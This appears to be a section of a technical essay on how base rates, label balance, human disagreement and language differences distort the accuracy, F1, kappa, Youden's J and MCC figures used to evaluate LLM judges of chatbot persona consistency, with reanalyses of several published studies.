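When a judge is used to train a chatbot, the pattern of its errors matters more than their number. Random errors tend to average out over many replies, but systematic ones affect what the chatbot learns. Training won't discourage a kind of contradiction that the judge always misses, and if the judge often flags harmless jokes, the chatbot may learn to stop joking. As contradictions become rarer during training, false alarms also make up a larger share of the penalties, reaching 495 of 555 at a base rate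 of 1%. The model that Abdulhai and colleagues trained for consistency rarely contradicted itself when Kim and colleagues questioned it, but it also avoided most of the questions. Nobody has shown that false alarms caused this, though penalising consistent statements could teach a chatbot to say less.

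## Why accuracy and agreement figures mislead

Papers often sum up a judge in one number, such as its accuracy or its rate of agreement with people. Most such numbers mix the judge's recall and specificity with the base rate of the test set. Accuracy does this in the simplest way. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *s* the specificity,

accuracy = *b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *s*.

When 5% of replies are inconsistent, specificity makes up 95% of the weight in accuracy. The invented judge, with a recall of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, has an accuracy of 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 93.25%. A judge that never flags anything is right about every consistent reply, so its accuracy is 95%. The gap is larger when 1% of replies are inconsistent, because the judge that never flags anything is then 99% accurate and the invented judge is 94.65% accurate.

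An accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of a judge that never flags an inconsistency, which is one minus the base rate of inconsistencies. Zheng and colleagues' classifiers were 75.7% to 80.4% accurate, compared with a baseline of about 63%.

The base rate can also change which of two judges looks better. The strict judge from the previous section (recall 0.95, specificity 0.80) is more accurate than the invented one on an evenly split set, at 0.875 against 0.775. At a base rate of 5%, it is less accurate, at 0.81 against 0.93. The two are equally accurate at a base rate of 30%.

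The base rate affects other common measures in different ways. The table shows them for the invented judge, whose error rates are the same in every column.

| Measure | Base rate 50% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.775 | 0.933 | 0.947 |
| F1, inconsistent class | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| F1, consistent class | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Kappa | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
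| Matthews correlation | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Youden's J | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |

### F1 and macro-F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller of the two. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × true flags / (2 × true flags + false alarms + misses).

At a base rate of 5%, the invented judge makes 300 true flags, 475 false alarms and 200 misses in 10,000 replies, so its F1 is 600 / 1,275, or 0.47. If the consistent reply is the positive class, the same verdicts give an F1 of 18,050 / 18,725, or 0.96, because the 9,025 correct passes replace the 300 true flags in the calculation. Many papers treat the consistent reply as positive, which gives even the never-flag judge an F1 of 0.97, slightly higher than the invented judge's.

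F1 also leaves out correct passes, the consistent replies that a judge doesn't flag. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give an example with 90 true flags, 10 misses and 10 false alarms. F1 is 0.90 whether there are no correct passes or 10,000, but the judge has wrongly flagged every consistent reply in the first case and about one in a thousand in the second.

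Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. It doesn't depend on which class is positive, and it gives the never-flag judge only 0.49 at a base rate of 5%. But macro-F1 still falls as contradictions become rarer, because precision for the inconsistent class falls.

### Kappa and chance agreement

Kappa corrects agreement for chance as follows:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

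Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each flagged the same share of replies but picked them at random. At a base rate of 5%, the gold labels mark 5% of replies as inconsistent and the invented judge flags 7.75%. By chance, both would flag 0.4% of replies and both would pass 87.6%, so they would agree on 88.0%. The observed agreement is 93.25%, which is 5.2 points above chance out of a possible 12, and the judge's kappa is 0.44.

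On an evenly split gold set, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is twice the accuracy minus one. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested a judge whose results almost fit this formula. It agreed with a human rater on 72% of answers to questions about a persona's knowledge, with a kappa of 0.44. They call that kappa moderate and a kappa of 0.12 slight. By such labels, the invented judge's agreement with the gold set would be moderate at a base rate of 50% and slight at 1%, with no change in its error rates.

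Kappa does expose the never-flag judge, which scores 0 at every base rate, but a judge with some skill can also score close to 0, or below it, when one class is very rare. Researchers call this the kappa paradox. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their instructions, the judge Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for one type of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two types that hardly occurred. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which concerns summaries of court rulings, reports a kappa of −0.11 alongside exact agreement of 78.6%.

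Suppose a judge and a human review the same 100 replies, and each flags a different one as inconsistent. They agree on 98% of the replies, but chance agreement is 98.02%, so kappa is −0.01.

The low kappa in this example is a fair description of the judge, which missed the only contradiction and raised a false alarm, although many researchers treat such values as an artefact. Baygin and colleagues compare two pairs of raters who each agree on 85 of 100 cases. Kappa is 0.70 for the pair with balanced classes and 0.32 for the pair with skewed ones. They conclude that the lower value doesn't indicate worse raters, but the second pair agreed on only 5 of the 20 cases that at least one of them had put in the rarer class. If the rarer class is contradictions, that is poor agreement on the cases that matter most. A very low kappa from a handful of contradictions may also be bad luck, and the four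 counts help a reader tell whether luck or poor judging explains it.

Some researchers replace kappa with measures that stay high when one class dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for its skewed test sets and reports two alternatives. PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, whatever the base rate. Gwet's AC1 uses a different estimate of chance agreement, which is small when nearly all items belong to one class. At a base rate of 5% these measures have the same flaw as accuracy:

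| Judge | Kappa | PABAK | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented judge | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Never flags anything | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Kim and colleagues report an agreement of 0.829 for PICon's judge. This is an AC1, so it doesn't by itself show how many contradictions the judge found. *SPASM* (2026), a study of simulated clients that sometimes start to echo the other speaker, is more informative because it reports both raw agreement and kappa for its human annotators. For its judges, it adds precision, recall and F1, measured on conversations where some echoing occurred.

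### Comparing chatbots: Youden's J and balanced accuracy

Youden's J and balanced accuracy do not depend on the base rate. Youden's J is recall minus the false-alarm rate, or equivalently recall plus specificity minus one. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. It equals (J + 1) / 2, so the two measures give the same information.

Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, explain J using students who copy some of the right answers in a yes-or-no exam and guess the rest. A student who copies half of them has an expected J of 0.5, however many of the right answers are "yes". A judge would match the invented judge's J of 0.55 if it were given the right verdict for 55% of replies and flagged one in nine of the others at random.

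Collot and colleagues argue that developers should choose a judge by J or balanced accuracy if they want to compare how often different models misbehave. Let *x* be the true share of inconsistent replies and *f* the false-alarm rate. The judge flags a share

*y* = *r* × *x* + *f* × (1 − *x*) = *f* + J × *x*.

(Solving this for *x* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction for a measured rate.) If the true shares of two chatbots differ by Δ*x*, the term *f* cancels and the flagged shares differ by

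Δ*y* = J × Δ*x*.

The judge multiplies the true difference between two chatbots' contradiction rates by J, which is 0.55 for the hypothetical judge. Suppose one chatbot contradicts its persona in 10% of replies and another in 4%. The judge flags 10.5% and 7.2% of their replies, so it reduces a 6-point difference to 3.3 points. If the true rates are 2% and 1%, it flags 6.1% and 5.55%. The first chatbot then contradicts its persona twice as often as the second but is flagged only about 10% more often.

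The previous section compared the precision of two judges at Meta at a base rate of 8.3%. The same two judges show how much the choice of metric can matter.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1, violations | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

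Judge B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, while Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy and J. The never-flag judge would have an accuracy of 0.92 on this set, higher than either judge's.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 scenarios. Each had three judges with random recall and false-alarm rates, and five models with violation rates between 1% and 50%. They defined the best judge as the one whose flags ranked the models most accurately. They then tested the judges on a simulated gold set and, for each metric, chose the judge that scored highest.

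| Metric used to choose | Chose the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

When violations were rare in the gold set, balanced accuracy still had the smallest loss, but the loss from using accuracy more than doubled. The exact percentages matter less because half the simulated judges were worse than guessing, and a developer would rarely consider such a judge.

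#### What J leaves out

J measures how much of a true difference between chatbots shows up in their flag rates, but false alarms also add random variation to the number of flags. To account for this variation, the next table gives the number of replies per chatbot needed for the expected difference in flags to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from noise. It covers the lenient, invented and strict judges.

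| Judge | J | True rates 20% and 30% | True rates 1% and 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (recall 0.20, specificity 0.999) | 0.20 | 970 | 8,000 |
| Invented (recall 0.60, specificity 0.95) | 0.55 | 400 | 14,500 |
| Strict (recall 0.95, specificity 0.80) | 0.75 | 340 | 23,700 |

The judge with the highest J needs the fewest replies when contradictions are common. When they are rare, the order reverses, and the lenient judge needs only a third as many replies as the strict one. Few comparisons in the simulation involved rare contradictions, because the models' violation rates were spread evenly between 1% and 50%.

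The same problem affects the judge from the previous section that flagged 40 of 200 bad responses and none of the 800 good ones. Collot and colleagues prefer a second judge, which flagged 50 of the bad responses and 20 of the good ones, because its J is 0.225 and the first judge's is 0.20. But distinguishing a model with 20% bad responses from one with 30% would take about 1,180 responses per model with the second judge, and about 950 with the first if its specificity really is 1.

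The derivation also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every chatbot. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, for example when a judge favours models related to itself. At true rates of 1% and 2%, the invented judge's flagged shares differ by only 0.55 points. If its false-alarm rate were 6% for the chatbot with the 1% true rate and 5% for the other, the difference would shift by about a point and the ranking would reverse.

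### When people read every flag

A judge that is good for comparing chatbots can be a bad choice for a team that reviews every flag. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, make this argument about hospital software that flags patients whose condition may be about to deteriorate. Such deterioration occurs on about 2% of patient-days. They compare two sample scores, Red and Blue.

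| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 85% | 70% |
| Precision | 11% | 30% |
| Alerts per day for 100 patients | 16 | 6 |
| Patients to examine per real case | 9 | 3 |

Red has the larger area under the ROC curve. It also has the higher J, about 0.70 compared with 0.66 for Blue, calculated from these figures. Romero-Brufau and colleagues consider Blue more useful, because Red's 16 alerts a day would disrupt the ward and staff would tire of them. They recommend reporting recall together with either precision, alerts per real case or alerts per day.

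A precision below 50% would be unacceptable for most diagnostic tests, but it can be acceptable for a medical alert, which only leads to a brief examination, because a missed case can be fatal. A false flag on a chatbot's reply is also quick to check, although few missed contradictions are as serious.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is a compromise between these positions. It is the ordinary correlation between verdicts and labels when both are written as 0 or 1. Chicco and colleagues show how it relates to J. If *q* is the share of replies that the judge flags,

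MCC = J × √(*b*(1 − *b*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))).

When contradictions are rare and a judge flags far more replies than are inconsistent, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) drops well below Youden's J, which is recall plus specificity minus 1. In one example, a classifier has a recall of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.95, but only one case in a thousand is positive. J is 0.94, MCC is 0.14, and about one flag in 50 is correct.

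Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommended the MCC over accuracy and F1, which can look far too good on unbalanced data. The later paper recommends it over balanced accuracy as well, because a high MCC guarantees that recall, specificity and precision are all high and that most passes are correct. It makes an exception for comparing classifiers tested on different datasets, and recommends J instead. A classifier with a recall and specificity of 0.7 has an MCC of 0.4 on an evenly split set, while a better one, with 0.8 for both, has an MCC of only 0.3 on a set where 5% of cases are positive. The same problem often arises when judges are tested in different languages.

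Collot et al. and Chicco et al. agree that no single number fully describes a judge. If a paper reports recall, specificity and the base rate, readers can calculate every measure in this section and recalculate it for the base rate they expect.

### Abdulhai and colleagues' agreement figures

Published agreement figures can be hard to interpret for other reasons too. Abdulhai and colleagues report both raw agreement and kappa for three ways of scoring a simulated speaker:

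- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that the judge finds consistent with the persona, such as Ethan's 3/5.
- Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines, from the second onwards, that conflict with no earlier line by the same speaker. In practice the judge reads the conversation so far, without the persona, and lists any earlier lines that clearly conflict with the new one.
- Q&A consistency depends on five multiple-choice questions that the judge writes about the persona. At each point in the dialogue, the simulated speaker answers them with the persona and the conversation in view, and the judge checks the answers against its own. The score is the share that match.

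The third score doesn't assess the replies themselves. A speaker could contradict the persona in conversation and still answer the questions correctly.

To test the judge, Abdulhai and colleagues recruited thirty people online to rate 75 lines of dialogue, 45 from three ordinary models (five for each model in each of three tasks) and 30 from models trained to be consistent. The raters saw the persona and the conversation so far, and scored each line's consistency from 1 to 6, where 4 or more meant consistent. For prompt-to-line consistency, the judge saw the line without the conversation, so it had less information than the raters.

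Their kappa is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters. The last column of the table gives the highest kappa possible at each level of agreement. With two labels, chance agreement in Fleiss' formula is at least 50%, so kappa can't exceed twice the observed agreement, minus one.

| Task | Score | Judge–human agreement | Reported kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chit-chat | Prompt-to-line | 74.55% | 0.504 | 0.491 |
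| Chit-chat | Line-to-line | 94.32% | 0.470 | 0.886 |
| Chit-chat | Q&A | 49.60% | 0.504 | −0.008 |
| Education | Prompt-to-line | 90.00% | 0.697 | 0.800 |
| Education | Line-to-line | 89.77% | 0.713 | 0.795 |
| Education | Q&A | 71.86% | 0.459 | 0.437 |
| Mental health | Prompt-to-line | 88.18% | 0.453 | 0.764 |
| Mental health | Line-to-line | 89.77% | 0.671 | 0.795 |
| Mental health | Q&A | 78.18% | 0.444 | 0.564 |

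In the chit-chat rows, line-to-line consistency has much higher agreement than prompt-to-line consistency but a lower kappa, which looks at first like the kappa paradox. The line-to-line agreement and kappa can both be correct if about 6% of the labels were "inconsistent". In that case, a judge that never flagged anything would also have agreed with people about 94% of the time.

The other two chit-chat rows are impossible if both columns describe the same pairs of verdicts. An agreement of 49.60%, no better than a coin toss, can't produce a kappa of 0.504. The prompt-to-line row and the Q&A row for education also have kappas slightly higher than their agreement figures allow. The two columns must measure different comparisons. Perhaps the kappas include agreement among the human raters, but Abdulhai and colleagues don't explain the difference.

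Their averages also differ between the text and the tables.

| Comparison | In the text | In the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and humans | 76.73%, kappa 0.400 | 80.03%, kappa 0.552 |
| Humans with each other | 69.16%, kappa 0.063 | 72.91%, kappa 0.303 |

In both the text and the tables, the judge agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. But the kappa between people is close to zero in the text and nearly five times as high in the tables, so a reader can't tell how reliable the human labels were.

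*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a study of 21 judges, reports raw agreement 34 to 41 points higher than kappa on MT-Bench, where judges choose the better of two chatbot answers. A judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. The paper attributes the gap to balanced labels raising chance agreement, but balanced labels lower it. A likelier explanation is that the study excluded items that human raters had called ties when calculating raw agreement, but apparently not when calculating kappa. With three equally common labels (A, B and tie), a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to an agreement of about 65%.

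### When people disagree about the labels

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that their judge is substantially more reliable than human raters, but this depends on what they compared the judge with. Suppose each person gives the majority's verdict with probability *a*, independently of the others. Two people agree if both side with the majority or both depart from it, which has probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². If they agree 72.91% of the time, *a* is about 0.84, so a person would match the majority about 84% of the time but match another person only about 73% of the time.

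If the judge was compared with the majority's verdict, it should have to beat 84%, and its 80.03% falls short. If it was compared with individual raters, the right standard is 73%, and the judge did better. Some of the figures suggest that the comparison was with a pooled label. People agreed on 70.82% of the education items, and if many people rated each item, no judge could match individual raters more than about 83% of the time, yet the reported agreement for prompt-to-line consistency was 90%.

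*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) describes the same problem with judges for software tasks. When human raters disagree, a judge compared with their pooled label often appears to match or surpass people. The study therefore adds a matched human baseline to the usual measure of agreement between raters.

Model judges can agree with individual people more than those people agree with each other. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators compared each of 175 pairs of dialogues. They agreed with each other 47.4% of the time (kappa 0.189) and with two model judges 59.0% of the time on average (kappa 0.337). Part of the disagreement came from ties, which annotators chose in 22% of ratings and the judges seldom chose. Without ties, agreement was 65.1% between annotators and 76.3% between annotators and judges. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended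 Task Execution*, the judge's kappa with each of three annotators was 0.693, 0.596 and 0.700, compared with 0.619 among the annotators. These results suggest that a model judge can apply a rule about as consistently as a person, but they don't show that the rule is right or that the judge would catch rare contradictions.

Low human agreement also damages the gold set, especially when contradictions are rare. Suppose the labellers miss 10% of inconsistent replies and wrongly mark 3% of consistent ones as inconsistent. The table shows how this would affect the judge's measured recall on a gold set of 10,000 replies if its errors were unrelated to the labellers'.

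| True base rate | Labelled inconsistent | Of these, really inconsistent | Measured recall, perfect judge | Measured recall, invented judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,650 | 4,500 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| 5% | 735 | 450 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 1% | 387 | 90 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

At a base rate of 1%, three-quarters of the "contradictions" in the gold set are labelling errors, so a perfect judge appears to miss most of the labelled contradictions and looks hardly better than the invented judge. Taking the majority of three labels would raise the perfect judge's measured recall from 0.23 to 0.79 if the labellers' errors were independent.

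A judge's errors probably aren't spread evenly across replies, because some replies are harder to label than others. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. A model judge giving yes-or-no verdicts scored 0.755 against the most common label when only two people had chosen it, and 0.80 when three or four had. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also finds that models disagree with people mostly on texts that people disagree about among themselves.

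If the same replies mislead both the judge and the labellers, the judge's measured recall will be higher than the table suggests, but some of its mistakes will be counted as correct. Extra labels help when a labeller has misread a reply or overlooked a line of the persona. They help much less with a reply like the agreeable speaker's offer to buy a friend dinner, because people can read everything correctly and still disagree about whether it is out of character.

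## Comparing languages with different label balance

Suppose a developer tests the invented judge on a chatbot's replies in two languages. The judge has a recall of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95 in both, but its accuracy is 93.25% in Language A and 81% in Language B. The gap comes entirely from label balance, the split between consistent and inconsistent replies in a test set. Inconsistent replies make up 5% of the test set in Language A and 40% in Language B. Accuracy weights recall by that share, so misses lower it far more in Language B.

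Label balance can also hide a weakness in the judge. Suppose its recall in Language A is only 0.30 and its specificity is 0.97. Its accuracy there is 93.65%, so it still appears to perform better than in Language B, where its accuracy is 81%. It is fairer to standardise the comparison by keeping each language's own recall and specificity but using the same base rate for both in the accuracy formula.

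| Base rate | Accuracy in Language A (recall 0.30, specificity 0.97) | Accuracy in Language B (recall 0.60, specificity 0.95) | Accuracy of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested (5% in A, 40% in B) | 93.65% | 81% | 95% in A, 60% in B |
| 40% in both | 70.2% | 81% | 60% |
| 10% in both | 90.3% | 91.5% | 90% |
| 5% in both | 93.65% | 93.25% | 95% |
| 1% in both | 96.3% | 94.65% | 99% |

When both languages have a base rate of 10%, the judge does better in Language B. Below 6.25% the order reverses again, because the judge's extra false alarms in Language B then outnumber its extra correct detections.

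The judge's low recall in Language A also distorts comparisons of the chatbot's consistency across languages. If the chatbot contradicts its persona in 10% of replies in both languages, the judge flags 5.7% of replies in Language A and 10.5% in Language B. The chatbot then seems to contradict its persona a little over half as often in Language A, because the judge misses more contradictions there.

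### Pooling hides the weak language

Some researchers combine all languages into one test set and report a single figure. With 1,000 replies in each language, the result looks like this:

| | Inconsistent replies | Flagged by the judge | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 50 | 15 | 0.30 |
| Language B | 400 | 240 | 0.60 |
| Pooled | 450 | 255 | 0.57 |

Eight in nine of the contradictions are in Language B, so recall in that language largely determines the pooled recall. A developer who saw only the pooled figure of 0.57 would not know that the judge misses 70% of contradictions in Language A. The plain average of the two recalls, 0.45, gives the languages equal weight but doesn't show the gap between them either.

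Pooling can also make a judge with no skill look skilled. A judge that flagged a random 5% of replies in Language A and a random 40% in Language B would, on average, flag contradictions and consistent replies at the same rate within each language. On the pooled set, however, its expected recall would be 36% and its expected false-alarm rate only 19%, because it flags more replies in the language that has more contradictions. A real judge could behave a little like this if it reacted to clumsy wording and the chatbot wrote more clumsily in the language where it also contradicted itself more.

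### Why label balance differs

Multilingual persona data often starts in English. *XPersona* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used machine translation to extend PersonaChat to Chinese, French, Indonesian, Italian, Korean and Japanese. Native speakers revised the validation and test dialogues, and could change both the dialogue and the persona as long as the two still agreed. The average edit distance, a count of changes per test dialogue, was 24 for French but 156 for Indonesian.

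A small change in translation can affect a label. In one persona, the speaker helped design the game StarCraft. The English line is "i helped designing it!", but the Indonesian line means "I'm the one who designed it". A strict reader might flag only the Indonesian line as inconsistent with the persona.

XPersona has no published base rate to compare across languages, because Lin and colleagues did not label replies as consistent or inconsistent. Their raters chose between whole dialogues on engagingness, interestingness and humanness. One example in the paper shows that a chatbot can depart from its persona differently in each language. The chatbot had the persona of a museum tour guide, and a computer science student greeted it in English. It called itself a bookkeeper for an art museum in English, a teacher in a museum in Chinese, and a teacher with no mention of a museum in Korean, while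 in Japanese it said it was at college.

For *SEADIALOGUES*, Al Kautsar, Candra and colleagues (2025) had four language models write 32,000 dialogues directly in eight Southeast Asian languages rather than translating them, with personas and topics adapted to each country. For four of the languages, three native speakers judged whether the dialogue reflected each speaker's persona traits. The table gives the average share of "yes" answers.

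| Model that wrote the dialogue | Indonesian | Javanese | Minangkabau | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 65% | 81% | 95% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57% | 80% | 92% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 83% | 94% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 19% | 81% | 71% |

Some of this variation comes from the models. Llama's Javanese dialogues scored 1.04 for fluency on a scale from 1 to 3, so they contained little readable text in which a persona could appear. Aya's Thai dialogues had a similar problem.

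The Indonesian persona scores probably reflect the annotators more than the models. Gemini's dialogues scored higher for fluency in Indonesian than in the other three languages, but its personas came through least often in Indonesian. All four models also have nearly the same persona score in Indonesian. Most likely, the Indonesian annotators wanted stronger evidence of a trait before they answered "yes".

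The rule for combining annotators' answers also affects the label balance. In Indonesian, about 60% of the individual answers were "yes", but the published results imply that about 40% of the final labels were. In Minangkabau, the share rose from about 91% to 97%. Al Kautsar and colleagues say they binarised the human scores but do not give the rule.

Filtering is another source of difference between languages. In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2025) had simulated users chat with eight open models in six languages, then asked GPT-4.1 to rate the dialogues. It gave the top score to over 80% of them in every language except German, where the share was about 70%, partly because Qwen models often mixed Chinese or English words into their German. For a smaller test set, the researchers excluded dialogues with this fault because a simple rule can detect it. Such a filter is reasonable,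 but it removes a different share of the bad dialogues in each language.

### Reworking a persona study by language

It is hard to find studies of persona contradiction that publish the numbers of true and false positives and negatives for each language. Al Kautsar and colleagues do report the precision, recall and accuracy of three judges in four languages, which is enough to work out the approximate counts. The published figures are consistent with about 800 verdicts per language, two for each of 400 dialogues.

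Al Kautsar and colleagues treat "trait shown" as the positive class, so their recall of 0.95 for Thai is a specificity under the convention used here. Their annotators also followed the broader rule that counts silence about a persona as an error, answering "no" when the traits were absent rather than only when they were contradicted.

The next table gives the converted figures for G-Eval, a prompting method that Al Kautsar and colleagues ran with GPT-4.1 mini. A flag means the judge found the traits absent.

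| Language | Base rate (traits absent) | Accuracy of never flagging | G-Eval's accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy at a 30% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minangkabau | 3% | 97% | 94.5% | 0.28 | 0.97 | 76% |
| Javanese | 31% | 69% | 79.5% | 0.33 | 1.00 | 80% |
| Thai | 51% | 49% | 58.4% | 0.24 | 0.95 | 74% |
| Indonesian | 60% | 40% | 42% | 0.03 | 0.99 | 70% |

G-Eval's published accuracies range from 42% in Indonesian to 94.5% in Minangkabau, but much of the gap comes from differences in label balance. At a common base rate of 30%, the accuracies fall between 70% and 80%, and Javanese ranks highest. G-Eval passes nearly everything in every language, so it scores well in Minangkabau, where nearly every speaker showed the traits. A judge that never flagged anything would have scored even higher there.

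Some real differences remain. G-Eval detected about 3% of the missing traits in Indonesian (from under 1% to about 6%, given rounding in the published figures) and about a quarter in Thai. The Minangkabau recall of 0.28 comes from detecting about seven of about 25 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.48. Minangkabau's true recall could therefore be the highest of the four languages or close to the second lowest.

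Label balance also affects which judge appears better. R3, a model trained to score text against a rubric, caught about half of the missing traits in Minangkabau, Javanese and Thai, and about a quarter in Indonesian, but its false-alarm rates were between 6% and 20%. Its balanced accuracy was higher than G-Eval's in all four languages, though in Minangkabau the difference depends on a few cases. Its ordinary accuracy was higher than G-Eval's in Thai (66.1% against 58.4%) but much lower in Minangkabau (82.8% against 94.5%). M-Prometheus was the most accurate judge in Minangkabau, at 96.5%, but caught only about four of the 25 cases.

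### Evidence that judges vary by language

Judges may still work better in some languages than in others. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) warns that a gap between languages may come from both the dialogues and the judge. In its simulated conversations, clinical cues were weaker outside English, and less consistent judging may have widened the gap. To separate the two causes, a study needs to control what the judge reads.

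#### The same items in every language

The cleanest design gives a judge translations of the same items, with the same labels. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) did this with 311 multiple-choice exam questions in 23 languages. They paired each question once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one, and asked the judge whether the answer was right. Half of the items in each language have a wrong answer, so label balance can't explain any gap between languages.

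The table compares GPT-6.1 and Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a cheaper model that outputs the probability of each verdict instead of text. The first three numeric columns show balanced accuracy, and the last shows Jev's AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

| Language | GPT-6.1 | Qwen3.8-27B | Jev | Jev's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.3% | 89.9% | 93.6% | 97.8% |
| Arabic | 94.7% | 85.0% | 90.7% | 95.7% |
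| Tajik | 96.6% | 80.5% | 87.1% | 96.0% |
| Burmese | 94.9% | 66.4% | 83.8% | 92.7% |
| Yoruba | 93.1% | 68.8% | 74.9% | 86.6% |

The gaps are large for the two cheaper judges and small for GPT-6.1. In languages with little training data, Jev accepted many wrong answers that it had rejected in English. These made up 8.25% of all items, or 16.5% of the wrong answers, compared with about 2% for GPT-6.1. Qwen's new errors were mainly rejections of correct answers. If the same pattern held for personas, Jev would miss more contradictions in such languages, while Qwen would raise more false alarms.

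Jev may lose some accuracy because of its threshold. By AUC, it separates right from wrong answers about as well in Tajik as in Arabic, but its balanced accuracy is 3.6 points lower in Tajik. Liu and colleagues used the same threshold for every language, accepting an answer if its probability was above 0.5. A stricter threshold for Tajik, chosen on separate labelled items, would probably recover part of the difference.

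Another of their tests shows why equal label balance is not enough for comparing languages. Judges had to detect invented details in article summaries in ten languages, and the articles differed between languages. Jev's balanced accuracy was 79.6% in English and 90.7% in Japanese, and English ranked eighth of the ten. On the translated exam questions, English was among Jev's best languages. The English summaries may have been harder to judge, and balanced accuracy doesn't correct for that.

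Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, also used translated items and made half of them wrong. They have a judge translate each item, assess the versions separately, and reconsider when the verdicts conflict. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 67.0% to 72.9% on a pronoun test and from 74.5% to 78.8% on a story-ending test. A majority vote across languages was unreliable, and cut accuracy on a third test from 58.6% to 49.0%. These gains are meaningful because the labels are balanced, but averages over languages don't show where a judge is weak.

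Fu and Lu also report Fleiss' kappa between the verdicts in different languages, but caution that a judge can be consistent and still wrong. Some of their kappas are hard to reconcile with their accuracies. GPT-4.1 was right 94.6% of the time on the story endings. If the labels were the same in every language, two languages should agree on at least 89% of items on average, which implies a kappa of at least 0.78. The reported value is 0.29. One possible cause is that the researchers drew the right or wrong answer separately for each language, so the same item could have different labels.

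#### The same instructions, different dialogues

*Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (Chung and Freienthal, 2026) cites Fu and Liu (2025), who found a kappa of only about 0.3 across 25 languages. A kappa this low shows that verdicts change with the language, but not which verdicts are wrong.

To find the source of such instability, Chung and Freienthal had six models write customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from identical instructions. GPT-5-mini then rated 100 dialogues per model and language. They reasoned that if the judge works the same way in each language, it should rank the six models in a similar order. They report that rankings for grammar, readability and fluency were stable across languages, with rank correlations of at least 0.70 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). For coherence, which covers slips such as a customer's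 name changing, they report correlations of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian.

In the same paper, however, the six models rank in nearly the same order by average coherence score in all three languages, with a rank correlation above 0.8 for every pair of languages. The near-zero figures presumably come from a different calculation, and they are weak evidence that judges fail at coherence in these languages.

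The rankings did change on another measure, in which the judge tried to work out the original instructions from the dialogue. GPT-4.1-mini's dialogues scored 0.62 in Estonian, the highest of the six, but only 0.34 in Finnish. Each model wrote different text in each language, and only the Estonian dialogues had human labels, so the design can't separate judge error from differences in how often each model actually made mistakes. Even in Estonian, three annotators agreed on the dialogues' coherence with a kappa of just 0.385.

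#### Balancing by a judge's own labels

Mendonça and colleagues tried to balance their test set by choosing 100 dialogues per language so that each type of fault, including self-contradiction, would be well represented. People then labelled the dialogues. But the selection relied on GPT-4.1's ratings, so the shares of faults that people found could still differ between languages. It also favoured faults that GPT-4.1 can detect, which inflates GPT-4.1's recall when it is later tested on the same dialogues.

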